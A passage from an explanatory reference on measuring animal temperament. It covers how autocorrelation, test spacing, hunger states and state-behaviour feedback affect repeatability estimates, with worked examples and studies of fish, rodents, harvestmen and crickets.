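Mitchell, Dujon and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal autocorrelation*, measured this carry-over in the spontaneous activity of guppies and house mice under stable laboratory conditions and found an autocorrelation above 0.4 in both species. At 0.4, about a sixth of a deviation remains after two steps and about 1% after five.

The researchers had already allowed for each animal's own trend over time, such as a fish gradually becoming less active as it gets used to the tests. A slow fluctuation around the trend remained. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that hormone or energy levels could cause it, since both can change slowly even when the surroundings don't.

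When they ignored the autocorrelation in their analysis, they overestimated R in both species, as well as how much individuals differed in their trends over time. Simulated data gave the same upward bias. This happens because an ordinary mixed model treats the deviations around an animal's average as independent. Independent deviations would cancel out quickly over repeated tests, so the model counts any difference that remains between the animals' averages as a lasting difference between individuals.

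The lag formula gives an estimate of the size of the error. With ten evenly spaced tests and an autocorrelation of 0.4, passing deviations add about 2.1 times as much variance to an animal's average as independent ones would. If the true R is 0.4, the ordinary model will give about 0.47 with ten tests and about 0.64 with only two. The bias in R can therefore be modest in a long series but severe in the two-test designs common in temperament research.

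Adding a term for autocorrelation to the model can reduce this bias, and Mitchell and colleagues supply code for fitting such a model. But the model needs enough tests per animal to estimate how the deviations fade. Two tests give only one correlation, which the model can't divide between trait and carry-over.

### More tests or longer gaps

A researcher with a fixed period for testing has to choose between many tests close together and fewer tests farther apart. The next table compares some schedules, again with a true R of 0.4 and a daily autocorrelation of 0.6. The middle column gives the average R an analyst would get by ignoring the autocorrelation. The last column gives the reliability of each animal's average score, which is the share of its variance that comes from the trait.

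| Schedule | R if the analyst ignores autocorrelation | Reliability of the average |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 tests on consecutive days | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 tests five days apart | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 5 tests on consecutive days | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 5 tests, one every third day | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 13 tests on consecutive days | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Closely spaced tests give the highest repeatability (R) but the least reliable averages. Two tests on consecutive days agree well because the animal is in nearly the same state for both, so the second test adds little information about the trait.

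Five tests at three-day intervals take 13 days, the same as 13 daily tests. The eight extra tests raise the reliability only from 0.70 to 0.72, and the estimate of R is further from the truth. Someone also has to catch the animal eight more times, which gives it more chances to get used to the apparatus. Daily testing is worthwhile if the researcher wants to study the fluctuations themselves, but it is an inefficient way to rank animals by temperament.

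The necessary gap depends heavily on r. To keep the carried-over part of the correlation below 0.05 when R is 0.4, the tests must be three steps apart if r is 0.4, five if it is 0.6, and 24 if it is 0.9. A small pilot study is worth running first, because a gap that works well for activity in guppies could be much too short for another behaviour or species.

### Short-term and long-term repeatability

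Nakagawa and colleagues warn that short-term estimates of R will probably mislead anyone who wants to know about lifetime consistency. Over a few days, outside influences such as the local food supply may vary more between individuals than within any one of them. A farmer who wants to know which calves will be difficult to handle this week can still use a short-term estimate, even if some of the difference between calves will be gone in a month.

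Both figures can come from one study if the researcher tests each animal in short bursts separated by long gaps, for example on three consecutive days in March and three more in June. Araya-Ajoy, Mathot and Dingemanse (2015), in *An approach to estimate short-term, long-term, and reaction norm repeatability*, set out a statistical model for data of this kind. In its simplest form it is

**score = population mean + individual's lasting deviation + deviation for that burst + residual**

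Suppose a mouse scores 112, 108 and 110 in March, then 101, 105 and 103 in June. Its average falls from 110 to 103. The small differences within each month look like error, but the 7-point drop between months suggests that something slower has changed. The overall average of 106.5 is the best simple estimate of the mouse's lasting level, although it rests on only two periods of testing.

The model estimates the variance of each of these parts across all the animals. The two kinds of repeatability are then

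**short-term R = (lasting variance + burst variance) / total variance**

**long-term R = lasting variance / total variance**

With a lasting variance of 0.4, a burst variance of 0.3 and a residual variance of 0.3, short-term R is 0.7 and long-term R is 0.4. The expected correlation is therefore 0.7 between two scores from the same burst and 0.4 between two scores from different bursts. The difference, 0.3, is the share of the variance that lasts for days but not for months.

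Araya-Ajoy and colleagues tested their model on simulated data for 120 squid, each tested four times a month for four months. They set the lasting, monthly and residual variances equal, so the true repeatability was about 0.67 in the short term and 0.33 in the long term. The model estimated 0.67 and 0.32. When they left out the monthly part, the estimated residual variance roughly doubled and the lasting variance rose from 0.31 to 0.36. With data from a single month, the model could not have separated monthly differences from lasting ones.

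The bursts must be short enough for the state to stay roughly constant, and the gaps long enough for it to fade. If the state changes a lot within a burst, some of its variance will count as residual and short-term R will be too low. If it lasts through the gap, long-term R will be too high.

For a fixed number of tests, however, spacing them all far apart ranks animals more reliably than grouping them in bursts. With the variances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and six tests per animal, the reliability of the average is 0.53 for a single burst of six, 0.67 for two bursts of three, 0.73 for three bursts of two, and 0.80 for six separate tests with a long gap before each. With six separate tests, a researcher can't distinguish a slow state from measurement error and so can't estimate short-term R, but doesn't need that estimate just to find out which animals are bold.

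Repeatability tends to fall over longer periods, at least for some characteristics. In *The repeatability of metabolic rate declines with time*, White, Schimpf and Cassey (2013) collected 122 estimates from 37 studies and found that repeatability was lower when measurements were further apart. Metabolic rate affects how quickly an animal gets hungry, so a change in it could well change a boldness score. Bell and colleagues likewise found that behaviour was more repeatable when the interval between observations was short. Neither result shows whether repeatability falls because passing states fade or because lasting characteristics change.

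### Do rodent anxiety tests measure a trait or a state?

Psychologists have used repeated tests to check whether the standard rodent tests measure trait anxiety. According to *Anxiety in Mice*, Belzung and Griebel considered the elevated plus maze and the light-dark test the most suitable for measuring state anxiety. In *What it takes to be at the top*, a study of stress and social dominance, the experimenters nevertheless used the plus maze, along with the open-field test, to measure both trait and state anxiety. They tested rodents before and after a period of stress, and interpreted the earlier scores as trait anxiety and the later ones as state anxiety. But an animal's state on the day also affects the earlier scores. To estimate the trait, they would have needed several earlier tests, far enough apart for passing states to change.

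Andreatini and Bacellar (2000), in *Animal models*, tested one group of mice twice on the plus maze, a week apart. Another group had two sessions of a "behavioural despair" test, which measures how long a mouse stays immobile. The intraclass correlation, another name for repeatability, was only 0.02 to 0.05. They also calculated kappa, which measures how often two tests put an animal in the same category, compared with chance:

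**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If researchers split the animals into an anxious half and a calm half at each test, chance alone puts 50% of them in the same half twice, so 60% agreement would give a kappa of 0.2. The mice's kappas were between 0.08 and 0.21, and Andreatini and Bacellar concluded that the scores probably reflect state more than trait.

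The result is a serious problem for using a single plus-maze score to measure temperament. A stable trait would raise the correlation between tests however far apart they are, so a correlation near zero after a week means that a trait can contribute little to the score. However, low repeatability doesn't show that the test measures state anxiety, because a test that recorded only noise would have low repeatability too. The better evidence that the score reflects state anxiety is that drugs which change anxiety also change the score.

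There are other reasons for caution. Correlations from small groups are imprecise. With 30 mice, for example, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.40, which includes the average repeatability of behaviour. The second visit to the maze may also measure something different, because the mouse now knows the layout. Benzodiazepines, a common class of anti-anxiety drug, make rodents spend more time on the open arms on a first visit but often not on a second. Breeders have also produced high- and low-anxiety lines of rats by selecting on plus-maze behaviour, which would probably not have worked if the scores reflected only each rat's state on the day.

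A week may not be long enough to remove the effects of earlier tests either. Andreatini and Bacellar (1999), in *The relationship between anxiety and depression in animal models*, found that a forced swim still made mice more anxious on the plus maze a week later. If some mice recover faster than others, the swim changes their ranking as well as their average score. Researchers who run several other tests between two maze sessions may therefore add new state differences while they wait for the old ones to fade.

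Results for the free-exploratory test are much better. In this test the animal can move freely between a familiar compartment and a new one, so nobody forces it into an exposed place. Teixeira-Silva, Antunes and colleagues (2009), in *The free-exploratory paradigm as a model of trait anxiety in rats*, retested rats after one week in one experiment and after four weeks in another. For the percentage of time in the new compartment, they found:

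| Time between tests | Intraclass correlation | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 week | 0.805 | 0.716 |
| 4 weeks | 0.760 | 0.255 |

The intraclass correlation hardly changed, but kappa fell sharply. Teixeira-Silva and colleagues conclude that reliability may decline over four weeks but still exists. The intraclass correlation is probably the better guide, because kappa ignores how far apart two scores are. A rat just above a category boundary can cross it with a small change in behaviour, and a few such rats can lower kappa considerably.

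A state that lasts a few days can't easily explain a correlation of 0.76 after four weeks, but a state that lasts for months could, as could conditions that never change during a study. Memory may also help preserve the original ranking. The compartment is no longer completely new at the second test, and a rat that explored it thoroughly the first time may go back more readily. Still, the contrast with the plus maze suggests that the choice of test matters at least as much as the time between tests.

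Varga and colleagues instead tried to measure trait anxiety with the ordinary tests. They define it as a tendency to respond to situations with high state anxiety, so combining many measurements of state should give a measurement of the trait. Roelofs and colleagues propose something similar for emotional traits in general, with tests spread across the animal's life.

The arithmetic supports the idea. If the deviations at different tests are unrelated, the reliability of an average of n scores is

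**reliability = nR / (1 + (n − 1) × R)**

With an R of 0.2, a single score has a reliability of 0.2, an average of three has 0.43, and an average of nine has 0.69. Two tests of exactly the same trait would therefore correlate at only 0.2 if animals took each test once, and at 0.43 if they took each test three times and their scores were averaged.

This fits the stronger correlations that Varga and colleagues found when they combined repeated tests. The combined scores also better predicted how the animals behaved in more threatening surroundings, which is more persuasive because it links the scores to a new situation instead of another test in the same apparatus. But averaging removes only deviations that differ between tests. If an animal is unwell throughout three weeks of testing, the effect will remain in its average however many scores the researchers combine.

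### What long gaps cost

The longer the gap between tests, the more likely the animal itself has changed. Young animals mature and old ones slow down, and Nakagawa and colleagues point out that repeatability in juveniles may not apply to adults. If every animal changes equally with age, the researcher can include age or test session in the model and the ranking will be unaffected. But if some change more than others, the ranking will change for reasons unrelated to their state on the day of the test.

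A real change in the trait lowers the retest correlation, just as measurement error does. Suppose R is 0.4 and the animals' true trait values a year apart correlate at 0.8. Once passing states have faded, the expected correlation between the two scores is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A perfectly stable trait with an R of 0.32 would give the same result. With only one score per animal each year, a researcher can't tell whether the test is poor or the animals have changed.

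Several tests in each year would help. If scores from weeks apart within the same year correlate at 0.4 in both years, but scores from different years correlate at only 0.32, something has changed between the years. Whether to call this a trait that has changed or a state that lasted for months is partly a matter of definition. Either description would fit the struggling rate of the zebra finches in *Assessing short- and long-term repeatability and stability of personality*.

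Autocorrelation can also make animals appear to age differently. A fish that is in a sluggish spell at the start of a study and a lively one at the end will seem to have become bolder. Mitchell and colleagues found this bias in individual trends. It is most likely when the study is only a few times longer than a typical spell. A longer study with several well-separated tests is less vulnerable to it.

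Long studies also lose animals to death, escape or failed recapture. If bold animals take more risks and die sooner, the survivors will be more alike than the original group, and R will probably fall even if no individual has changed.

The best gap is therefore long enough for passing states to fade but much shorter than the time over which the trait might change. To look for it, a researcher can plot the correlation between scores against the time between tests. If the correlation drops over the first few days and then stays level for several weeks, any gap within the level period will do, and the correlation there estimates R for a trait that lasts at least that long. If the correlation keeps falling, there is no natural boundary between trait and state, and the researcher has to choose a gap that matches the period over which the score will be used.

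## Testing the same animals in more than one state

When researchers can control a state such as hunger, a stronger test is to measure every animal both fed and hungry and check whether the same ones are bold each time. Waiting for hunger or stress to vary by chance takes a long time, and the researchers may never learn which state changed the scores. About half the animals should be tested fed first and the rest hungry first, so that the effect of getting used to the apparatus isn't mistaken for the effect of hunger.

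### A line for each animal

Biologists describe the results with a reaction norm, a line that shows how one individual's behaviour changes with its state or surroundings. *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data* calls the line's intercept the individual's "behavioral type" and its slope the individual's plasticity. In *Behavioural reaction norms*, Dingemanse, Kazem and colleagues (2010) proposed studying the two together because an animal's average level of behaviour and its responsiveness are complementary aspects of the same individual.

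If fed is coded as 0 and hungry as 1, the intercept is the animal's expected score when fed and the slope is the change when it is hungry:

**score = (population mean + individual's intercept) + (average slope + individual's slope) × hunger + residual**

Suppose the average animal scores 100 for boldness when fed and 125 when hungry. Animal A scores 110 when fed and 120 when hungry, so its slope is 10. Animal B scores 90 when fed and 130 when hungry, so its slope is 40. A is bolder than B when both are fed but not when both are hungry. Subtracting the average effect of hunger, 25, from both hungry scores would still leave B ahead, 105 to 95.

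Three quantities describe how much the lines differ across a population: the variance of the intercepts, the variance of the slopes, and the covariance between them, which is negative if animals that are bold when fed tend to gain less boldness from hunger. From these,

**variance among fed animals = intercept variance**

**variance among hungry animals = intercept variance + slope variance + 2 × covariance**

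**covariance between fed and hungry values = intercept variance + covariance**

If the intercept variance is 0.4, the slope variance is 0.6 and their covariance is −0.3, the variance among fed animals is 0.4. The variance among hungry animals is 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.6, which is also 0.4. But the covariance between an animal's fed and hungry values is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so their correlation is only 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

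If the residual variance is 0.6, repeatability is 0.4 in either state. A researcher who tests only fed animals, or only hungry ones, would keep finding much the same ranking. But if the values follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen animals have the same true order in both states only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Good repeatability within one state doesn't show that a trait holds across states.

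An adjusted repeatability wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the adjustment removes only the average effect of hunger. If each animal were tested twice when fed and twice when hungry, and all the tests were analysed together, the adjusted repeatability would be about 0.2. A noisy test of a perfectly stable trait could also give a value that low.

### Parallel, fanning and crossing lines

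If all the slopes are equal, hunger shifts every animal's true value by the same amount, and the correlation between true fed and hungry values is 1. The researcher can then test in whichever state is convenient, apply one correction for hunger, and claim that the ranking holds in both states. Dingemanse and Wolf's *Models for adaptive personality differences* uses this pattern of parallel lines to illustrate consistent individual differences, with the rank order maintained over time or contexts.

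Lines can also fan out without crossing. Suppose an animal that is 10 points above average when fed is 15 above when hungry, and one that is 10 below when fed is 15 below when hungry. If the variance among animals is 0.4 when fed, it rises to 0.9 when hungry (0.4 × 1.5²). With a residual variance of 0.6 in both states, repeatability rises from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the true ranking hasn't changed. A difference in repeatability between fed and hungry animals is therefore poor evidence that hunger changes their ranking. In this case, the researcher can claim to know which animals are bolder in both states, but not that the gaps between them are the same size.

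Biologists also find such changes in spread with other conditions. *Great tits differ in glucocorticoid plasticity in response to spring temperature* describes a "fanning-in" pattern, in which birds with high baseline corticosterone had more negative slopes as spring temperatures rose. *Among-individual variation in thermal plasticity of fish metabolic rates causes profound variation* reports that the repeatability of metabolic rate in fish depended strongly on water temperature.

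Sometimes animals appear to differ in how they respond to hunger only because of the scale used. If hunger halves every fish's emergence time, two fish that took 200 and 80 seconds when fed will take 100 and 40 when hungry. The gap between them shrinks from 120 seconds to 60 but stays the same on a logarithmic scale, so researchers should check both scales before concluding that individuals respond differently.

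The claim is most limited when the animals' lines cross, meaning that their ranking changes between states. If scores in the two states correlate at 0.25, researchers can call an animal "bold when fed" or "bold when hungry", but not simply "bold". An average over both states is still a legitimate score, but it predicts behaviour in either state less well than an equally reliable score from that state alone. Someone who wants to know how animals will behave where food is scarce would do better to test them hungry.

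### Zebrafish in three hunger states

In *State or personality trait*, a 2025 preprint that had not been peer reviewed, Singh, Sharma and colleagues tested adult male zebrafish on the day of feeding and after 24 and 48 hours without food. In each of two cycles, every fish took each test twice in each hunger state, giving twelve scores per fish for most comparisons. The tests included an open field, an emergence test and a choice between shoals of different sizes.

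Hungry fish left the shelter sooner, but hunger did not affect their exploration of the open field. Open-field behaviour was also the only measure with significant repeatability, and individual fish did not differ consistently in how hunger affected it. On these results, the open-field lines are flat and roughly parallel, which is about the best result possible for a temperament test. Emergence looks like a much worse trait measure in this population, because hunger changed the scores and the differences between fish were not significantly repeatable.

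The study detected no differences between the slopes, but slopes are hard to estimate, and a study can easily miss moderate differences. The fish also became bolder from one cycle to the next in both tests. Without the repeated cycles and hunger states, researchers could have mistaken some of that change for an effect of hunger.

Hunger affected social behaviour in a more complicated way. Hungry fish more strongly preferred a shoal of four to a shoal of two, but only in the second cycle, and the effect disappeared when the researchers added a single fish as a third option. An experimenter who ran only one cycle would have found no effect of hunger on shoal choice.

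### Harvestmen, and a retracted spider study

The average score can stay the same while individuals become less consistent. In *Starvation decreases behavioral consistency in a Neotropical harvestman*, Segovia, Moura and Willemart (2019) tested 73 female harvestmen, arachnids related to spiders. The experimenter held each one by a hind leg, dropped it from about 20 cm and timed how long it stayed still, up to 20 minutes. A short time counted as bold. Each female took the test twice on consecutive days when sated, and twice after about two weeks without food. Roughly half were tested sated first, and the rest were tested starved first.

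Starvation had no detectable effect on the average time. The medians were 114 and 100 seconds in the two sated tests and 110 and 98 seconds in the two starved ones. But repeatability was 0.40 when the animals were sated, 0.19 when they were starved, and 0.15 over all four tests.

Segovia and colleagues found a significant difference in consistency between the starved and sated states (t-test, p = 0.037). This is hard to reconcile with their standard errors, which imply that the difference of 0.22 is only about 1.5 times its standard error. They also took the square root of the times for starved animals but apparently not for sated ones, so the two consistency estimates are on different scales. The evidence that starvation lowers consistency is therefore suggestive but not strong.

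The three repeatabilities also give a rough estimate of how well the ranking held between states. Four tests make six pairs, two within a state and four across states. If the average over all six is 0.15, the correlation between a sated score and a starved score must be about 0.07. Dividing that by the geometric mean of the two within-state figures, to correct for noise, gives a true correlation of about 0.27, close to the worked example above. But this estimate is very uncertain, because the published interval for the overall figure alone would allow anything from no relationship to a correlation of nearly 0.9.

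The time between tests is another possible explanation. Tests in the same state were a day apart, but females tested sated first were not tested starved until about two weeks later. Temporary states other than hunger would have made scores from consecutive days more alike. Alternating the sated and starved tests, with similar gaps between them all, would have avoided this problem.

A better-known study of spiders, *Prolonged food restriction decreases body condition and reduces repeatability in personality traits* (Lichtenstein, DiRienzo and colleagues, 2016), appeared to show the same loss of consistency. It reported that long food restriction sharply reduced the repeatability of boldness and aggressiveness in two of three species. The journal's editors retracted it in 2021 at the request of three of its authors, after anomalies were found in the raw data, and the retraction note describes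 the conclusions as unreliable. The study therefore should not be counted as evidence linking hunger to low repeatability, although Segovia and colleagues cited it in support of their own results two years before the retraction.

### Sticklebacks that eat during the test

Hunger can change within a single test if the animal finds food. MacGregor, Cottage and Ioannou (2021), in *Suppression of personality variation in boldness during foraging in three-spined sticklebacks*, gave 64 fish one 40-minute trial a day for four days. The trials alternated between an arena with 50 bloodworms in a dish and the same arena without food. Half the batches started with food. The researchers compared how long each fish spent near its refuge in the first five minutes and in the last five:

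| | Correlation between the two trials, first five minutes | Correlation between the two trials, last five minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Food in the arena | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| No food | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The fall from 0.73 to 0.43 was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the change without food was not. MacGregor and colleagues conclude that foraging can suppress differences in personality. The fish were less consistent at the end of a feeding trial than at its start, but no less consistent than fish in an arena without food. It seems at least as plausible that food made the fish unusually consistent at first and that this effect faded as they ate.

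Bolder fish, which left the refuge sooner in trials without food, changed their refuge use more between the start and end of feeding trials. Some spent more time in the open, while others retreated. Bolder fish were also more likely than shy fish to feed at the start but not at the end, which suggests that some had eaten their fill. These results fit lines that cross, but the measure exaggerates the contrast between bold and shy fish. A shy fish that stayed near its refuge throughout scored the full 300 seconds in both periods, so it could not show a change.

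The time taken to leave the refuge was much steadier. It correlated at 0.53 between the two trials without food and at 0.62 between the two with food, and the fish's averages in the two treatments correlated at 0.75. That is about as high as the noise within each treatment allows, so the ranking seems to have held fully. However, the fish were about equally hungry in both treatments when they emerged, so this doesn't prove that boldness survives a change in hunger. The researchers fed all the fish after each day's trials, and the fish could smell the bloodworms but not see them until they had left the refuge.

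### Sea bass before and after a fast

Killen, Marras and McKenzie (2011), in *Fuel, fasting, fear*, kept young sea bass without food for seven days and measured their oxygen consumption throughout to determine each fish's metabolic rate. Before and after the fast, they startled each fish by dropping a pipe into the water, offered it five food pellets in the same spot, and filmed it for ten minutes. They did this three times in each state and averaged the results for 36 fish.

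On average, the fish took 352 seconds to reappear from cover before the fast and 273 seconds after it, but that change was not statistically significant; only the increase in activity was. The fish's ranking was moderately consistent between the two states for activity (a correlation of 0.52), but barely consistent for time in the open (0.20) or time to reappear (0.12). *Context dependency of trait repeatability* had suggested that differences in risk-taking among sea bass persist through a week's fast. In this experiment, that was broadly true of activity but not of the two measures of boldness.

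Metabolic rate helps explain why the fish responded differently. It predicted risk-taking only after the fast, when it accounted for 21% of the variation in a combined score. This is probably because fish with high metabolic rates lost weight faster, and the fish that lost the most weight tended to become bolder. On the published regression line, a fish losing 0.4% of its weight a day would take about 25 seconds longer to reappear after the fast than before it, while one losing 0.7% would reappear about 165 seconds sooner. The rate of weight loss accounts for only 13% of the variation in these changes, so many fish were far from the line.

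Killen and colleagues call the combined effect of metabolic rate and fasting "synergistic". A fish's metabolic rate predicts the slope of its reaction norm but not the intercept, so a biologist who measured only fed fish would miss the link between metabolism and boldness that appears in fasted fish. The differences in slope are also easier to believe because they go along with a measured difference in physiology.

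The low correlations are harder to interpret because every fish was fed first and fasted second, and spent the week between in a small chamber. The changes could therefore come partly from confinement, experience of the test or the passage of time. A comparison group kept in the chambers with food for the same week would have separated these influences from hunger. With 36 fish, the correlation of 0.12 also has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.43. Even a correlation of 0.43 would mean that the fish's ranking in one state only weakly predicted their ranking in the other, but some of that weakness could be due to noise within each state.

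### How many animals and tests the slopes need

One fed score and one hungry score per animal are not enough. The difference between them contains the animal's slope and the errors of both scores, and nothing in the data can separate these. Two tests in each state are the minimum, and more are better. With n tests per state,

**reliability of one animal's slope = slope variance / (slope variance + 2 × residual variance / n)**

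The next table uses the earlier example, with a residual variance of 0.6 and a repeatability of 0.4 in each state. The last two columns show roughly how many animals are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that their ranking is not fully preserved between the fed and hungry states, using the correlation between the animals' fed and hungry averages.

| Tests per state | Reliability of one animal's slope | Animals needed if the true correlation is 0.25 | Animals needed if it is 0.75 |
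|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.50 | 34 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 23 | 125 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 13 | 50 |

These are minimum figures, because they treat the repeatability within each state as known, when the researcher usually has to estimate it from the same animals. A less repeatable test requires more animals. For the harvestmen, whose scores when starved agreed poorly, about 70 animals are needed if the true correlation is 0.25, which is almost the number tested. Experiments of the usual size can therefore detect a large change in ranking caused by hunger, but would often miss a smaller one. A researcher with 40 animals and two tests per state should not report parallel lines just because the differences in slope were not significant.

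Balancing the test order across animals can still leave individual slopes biased. If every animal scores five points higher in the second state it experiences, slopes will be five points too high for animals that started fed and five too low for those that started hungry. The average slope is still correct, but the spread of slopes is too large unless the analyst includes test order in the model. With four tests, the order fed, hungry, hungry, fed (or the reverse) cancels a steady trend for each animal, provided the animal has time to recover from each change of diet.

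A single animal can strongly affect the result. In *Experimental Food Restriction Reveals Individual Differences in Corticosterone Reaction Norms*, the statistical support for different slopes was negligible until the researchers removed one individual with an extremely high hormone level, and modest afterward. Plotting every animal's line lets readers see whether a pattern depends on two or three animals.

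Even a well-estimated slope may change over time. *Is behavioural plasticity consistent across different environmental gradients and through time?* raises the possibility that an individual's responsiveness depends on its state. Testing this requires repeating the whole set of fed and hungry tests later, as the two zebrafish cycles allowed. *Individual differences in song plasticity in response to social stimuli* similarly compares recordings of male birds made on different days. The slopes were moderately repeatable, but the intervals were wide because few males had enough recordings.

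A researcher who can't run that many tests can still report the correlation between the animals' average scores when fed and when hungry, along with its uncertainty interval and the repeatability of scores within each state. This shows how far the ranking of animals holds across the two states without requiring a reliable slope for any individual animal.

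## States that last as long as the study

Suppose two wild birds are hungry every time a researcher tests them. One has a fast metabolism and uses up its food quickly. The other has an ordinary metabolism but lives on a territory with little food. If hunger makes a bird leave its shelter early, both will look bold in every test, no matter how many tests there are or how far apart they are. To tell the birds apart, the researcher has to change something, such as which territory each bird lives on. If they swapped territories, the bird with the ordinary metabolism would eat well and become slower to leave, while the other would still be hungry.

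Biologists disagree about whether hunger of this kind is part of a bird's temperament. They also need to explain why it lasts, because energy reserves can change within hours. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* points out that several theories use such changeable states to explain lasting differences in behaviour. Those theories work only if something keeps the animals' states different from one another.

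### Feedback between state and behaviour

Some states may last as long as the study because of feedback, in which an animal's state changes its behaviour, which then changes its state. *Animal personality and state–behaviour feedbacks* (Sih, Mathot and colleagues, 2015) reviews theories of this kind. Positive feedback pushes an animal's state further in the direction it has already moved, so differences between animals grow or persist. Negative feedback pushes the state back, so differences disappear.

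Hunger could produce either short-lived or lasting differences in boldness. A hungry animal may take risks to feed and become cautious once full, while a well-fed one hides and uses up its reserves, so their reserves converge. But if animals in good condition escape predators more easily, as assumed in the state-dependent safety hypothesis, they can forage boldly at less risk and so stay in good condition, while weak animals hide, eat little and stay weak.

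Sih and colleagues describe the loop with two equations. Without random variation, and with state and behaviour both measured from the population average, they are

**state now = previous state + a × previous behaviour**

**behaviour now = c × state now**

The coefficient a is the effect of behaviour on state, and c is the effect of state on behaviour. Each step multiplies the difference between two animals by 1 + a × c, so the difference grows when a × c is positive.

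In their illustration, two animals start with states of 0.1 and −0.1, and each coefficient is either 0.3 or −0.3. If both coefficients are 0.3, the better-fed animal is bolder than average by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and that boldness raises its state to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.109. The gap between the animals grows by 9% at every step, from 0.2 to about 1.1 after twenty steps. If only one coefficient is negative, the gap shrinks by 9% at every step, to about 0.03 after twenty. If both are negative, the gap also grows. This can happen when animals with good prospects protect them by avoiding risks, while animals with poor prospects take risks that make their prospects worse.

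Real differences can't grow forever, because an animal can only get so fat or so bold. Sih and colleagues expect the differences to level off. A researcher who arrives after that will find stable differences in both hunger and boldness, and no sign of how they began.

The shrinking case corresponds to an autocorrelation of 0.91 per step. If a step is a day, the difference halves in a little over a week, so a long enough gap between tests will remove most of it. Under positive feedback, a longer gap gives the animals more time to diverge.

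The direction of the loop can depend on the animals' surroundings. In one model that Sih and colleagues describe, animals forage in pairs, and foraging together is safer or brings in more food. The hungrier animal is more willing to take risks, but its better-fed partner forages only in company and so always forages efficiently. The hungrier animal never catches up, so it stays hungrier and bolder. An animal foraging alone would eat until it was no longer hungry.

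The risk of starvation can also reverse the loop. Checking whether a poor feeding site has improved uses energy now but may bring more food later. When starvation is unlikely, only animals with good reserves can spare the energy to check, so they stay ahead. But if starvation is likely, the hungriest animals have to search for something better, which lets them catch up.

There is much more theory than evidence for these loops. Of the fourteen mechanisms that Sih and colleagues list, six come from mathematical models, six from verbal arguments and only two from empirical papers. One of the two concerns cannibalistic salamander larvae. Larvae with wide mouths eat more of their neighbours, grow faster and can then eat still more, but the threat of predators makes them less active and breaks the loop. *Developmental feedbacks and the emergence of individuality* notes that biologists often cite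 feedback to explain individual differences but know very little about what causes it. Feedback could explain why a particular animal stays hungry, but a researcher would need to test that.

### Changing the state and watching what happens

Sih and colleagues recommend changing the state experimentally and then following the animals. A lasting change in behaviour suggests positive feedback, while a return to the old behaviour suggests negative feedback.

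That test needs a refinement when animals might differ in metabolism or territory. A researcher could give the hungriest birds extra food until their reserves match the other birds', then stop. If the reserves continue to match, or if different birds become the hungriest, the original difference came from the birds' history, perhaps amplified by feedback. If the same birds become the hungriest again, something outside the feedback loop is keeping them hungry. Swapping their territories with those of other birds would then help show whether the cause is the territory or the bird.

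Feedback also complicates the usual advice to control the state. Sih and colleagues argue that researchers should not routinely correct scores for energy reserves or body size, or give every animal the same social surroundings, because this can remove evidence of a feedback loop from the data. If the states were recorded, the analyst can easily handle this by calculating repeatability (R) both with and without the correction. Feeding all the animals before the test is harder to undo, because researchers then don't know how the animals would have behaved in their usual states.

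### Why a strong effect of hunger can explain few lasting differences

If lasting states were a major source of temperament, an animal's usual state should predict its usual behaviour well. Niemelä and Dingemanse (2018) tested this in *Meta-analysis reveals weak associations between intrinsic state and personality* by pooling studies of metabolism, hormones, energy reserves and body size. They found that only 22% of the studies claiming to estimate the link between state and behaviour at the level of individuals had done so.

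The problem is that an ordinary correlation mixes lasting differences between animals with changes within each animal:

**overall correlation = lasting correlation × √(R of state × R of behaviour) + short-term correlation × √((1 − R of state) × (1 − R of behaviour))**

The short-term correlation describes whether an animal behaves unusually on days when its state is unusual. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* reports an overall correlation of 0.18 between resting metabolic rate and distance moved in an open field among 797 fish. If both measures had an R of 0.4, the formula would become 0.18 = 0.4 × lasting correlation + 0.6 × short-term correlation. The lasting correlation could then be 0.45 with no short-term correlation, or zero with a short-term correlation of 0.3. Telling these possibilities apart requires repeated measurements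 of both state and behaviour.

In the studies that did estimate the individual-level link, bolder, more aggressive, more active or more exploratory animals tended to have higher metabolic rates and hormone levels, and to be heavier or larger. But state and behaviour shared only about 5% of the variation among individuals, a correlation of about 0.22.

The 5% is compatible with the 26% average rise in risk-taking that Moran and colleagues found in poorly fed animals. They measured how a group's average changes when experimenters change the animals' food. The 5% depends on how much animals usually differ in their states, as well as on how strongly state affects behaviour. A state can strongly affect behaviour and still explain few lasting differences between animals, if every animal is in that state about equally often.

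In the population from the start of this reference, hunger adds 25 points to a score and the trait variance is 100. Suppose half the animals are hungry at 40% of their tests and the other half at 60%, regardless of temperament. Hunger then makes the two groups' average scores differ by 5 points, which adds only 6.25 to the among-individual variance, or about 6% of the new total. It also adds 150 to the variance within individuals. Hunger is therefore the largest influence on any single score but has little to do with which animals are usually bold.

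The studies also measured different things, since a high metabolic rate or a heavy body is not the same as hunger. The results even seem to conflict, because poorly fed animals took more risks in the experiments while heavier animals were often bolder. But an animal may well become bolder when it loses weight even though heavy animals are bolder on average. So neither meta-analysis shows how bold a permanently hungry animal would be.

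Niemelä and Dingemanse suggest several explanations for the low figure. An animal's internal states may not matter much for personality, or other causes may matter more. The effects of state may also be nonlinear or depend on combinations of states, or the available studies may have been poor tests of the theory. Four unrelated states that each shared 5% of the variation would together account for 20%, though metabolism, weight and size are probably related. Averaging could also hide strong links in opposite directions, which Sih and colleagues would expect if the surroundings determine the direction of feedback. Still, anyone who claims that a population's temperament differences are really differences in metabolism or reserves needs direct evidence from that population.

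### Crickets moved between burrows

Surroundings can also produce lasting differences. In *Individual versus pseudo-repeatability in behaviour*, Niemelä and Dingemanse (2017) tested how much surroundings affect flight initiation distance in wild field crickets, which is how near a threat can come before the animal flees. Some adult crickets moved between burrows naturally, the researchers carried others to new burrows, and they forced a third group to stay where it was.

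| Adult crickets | Variance due to the individual | Variance due to the burrow |
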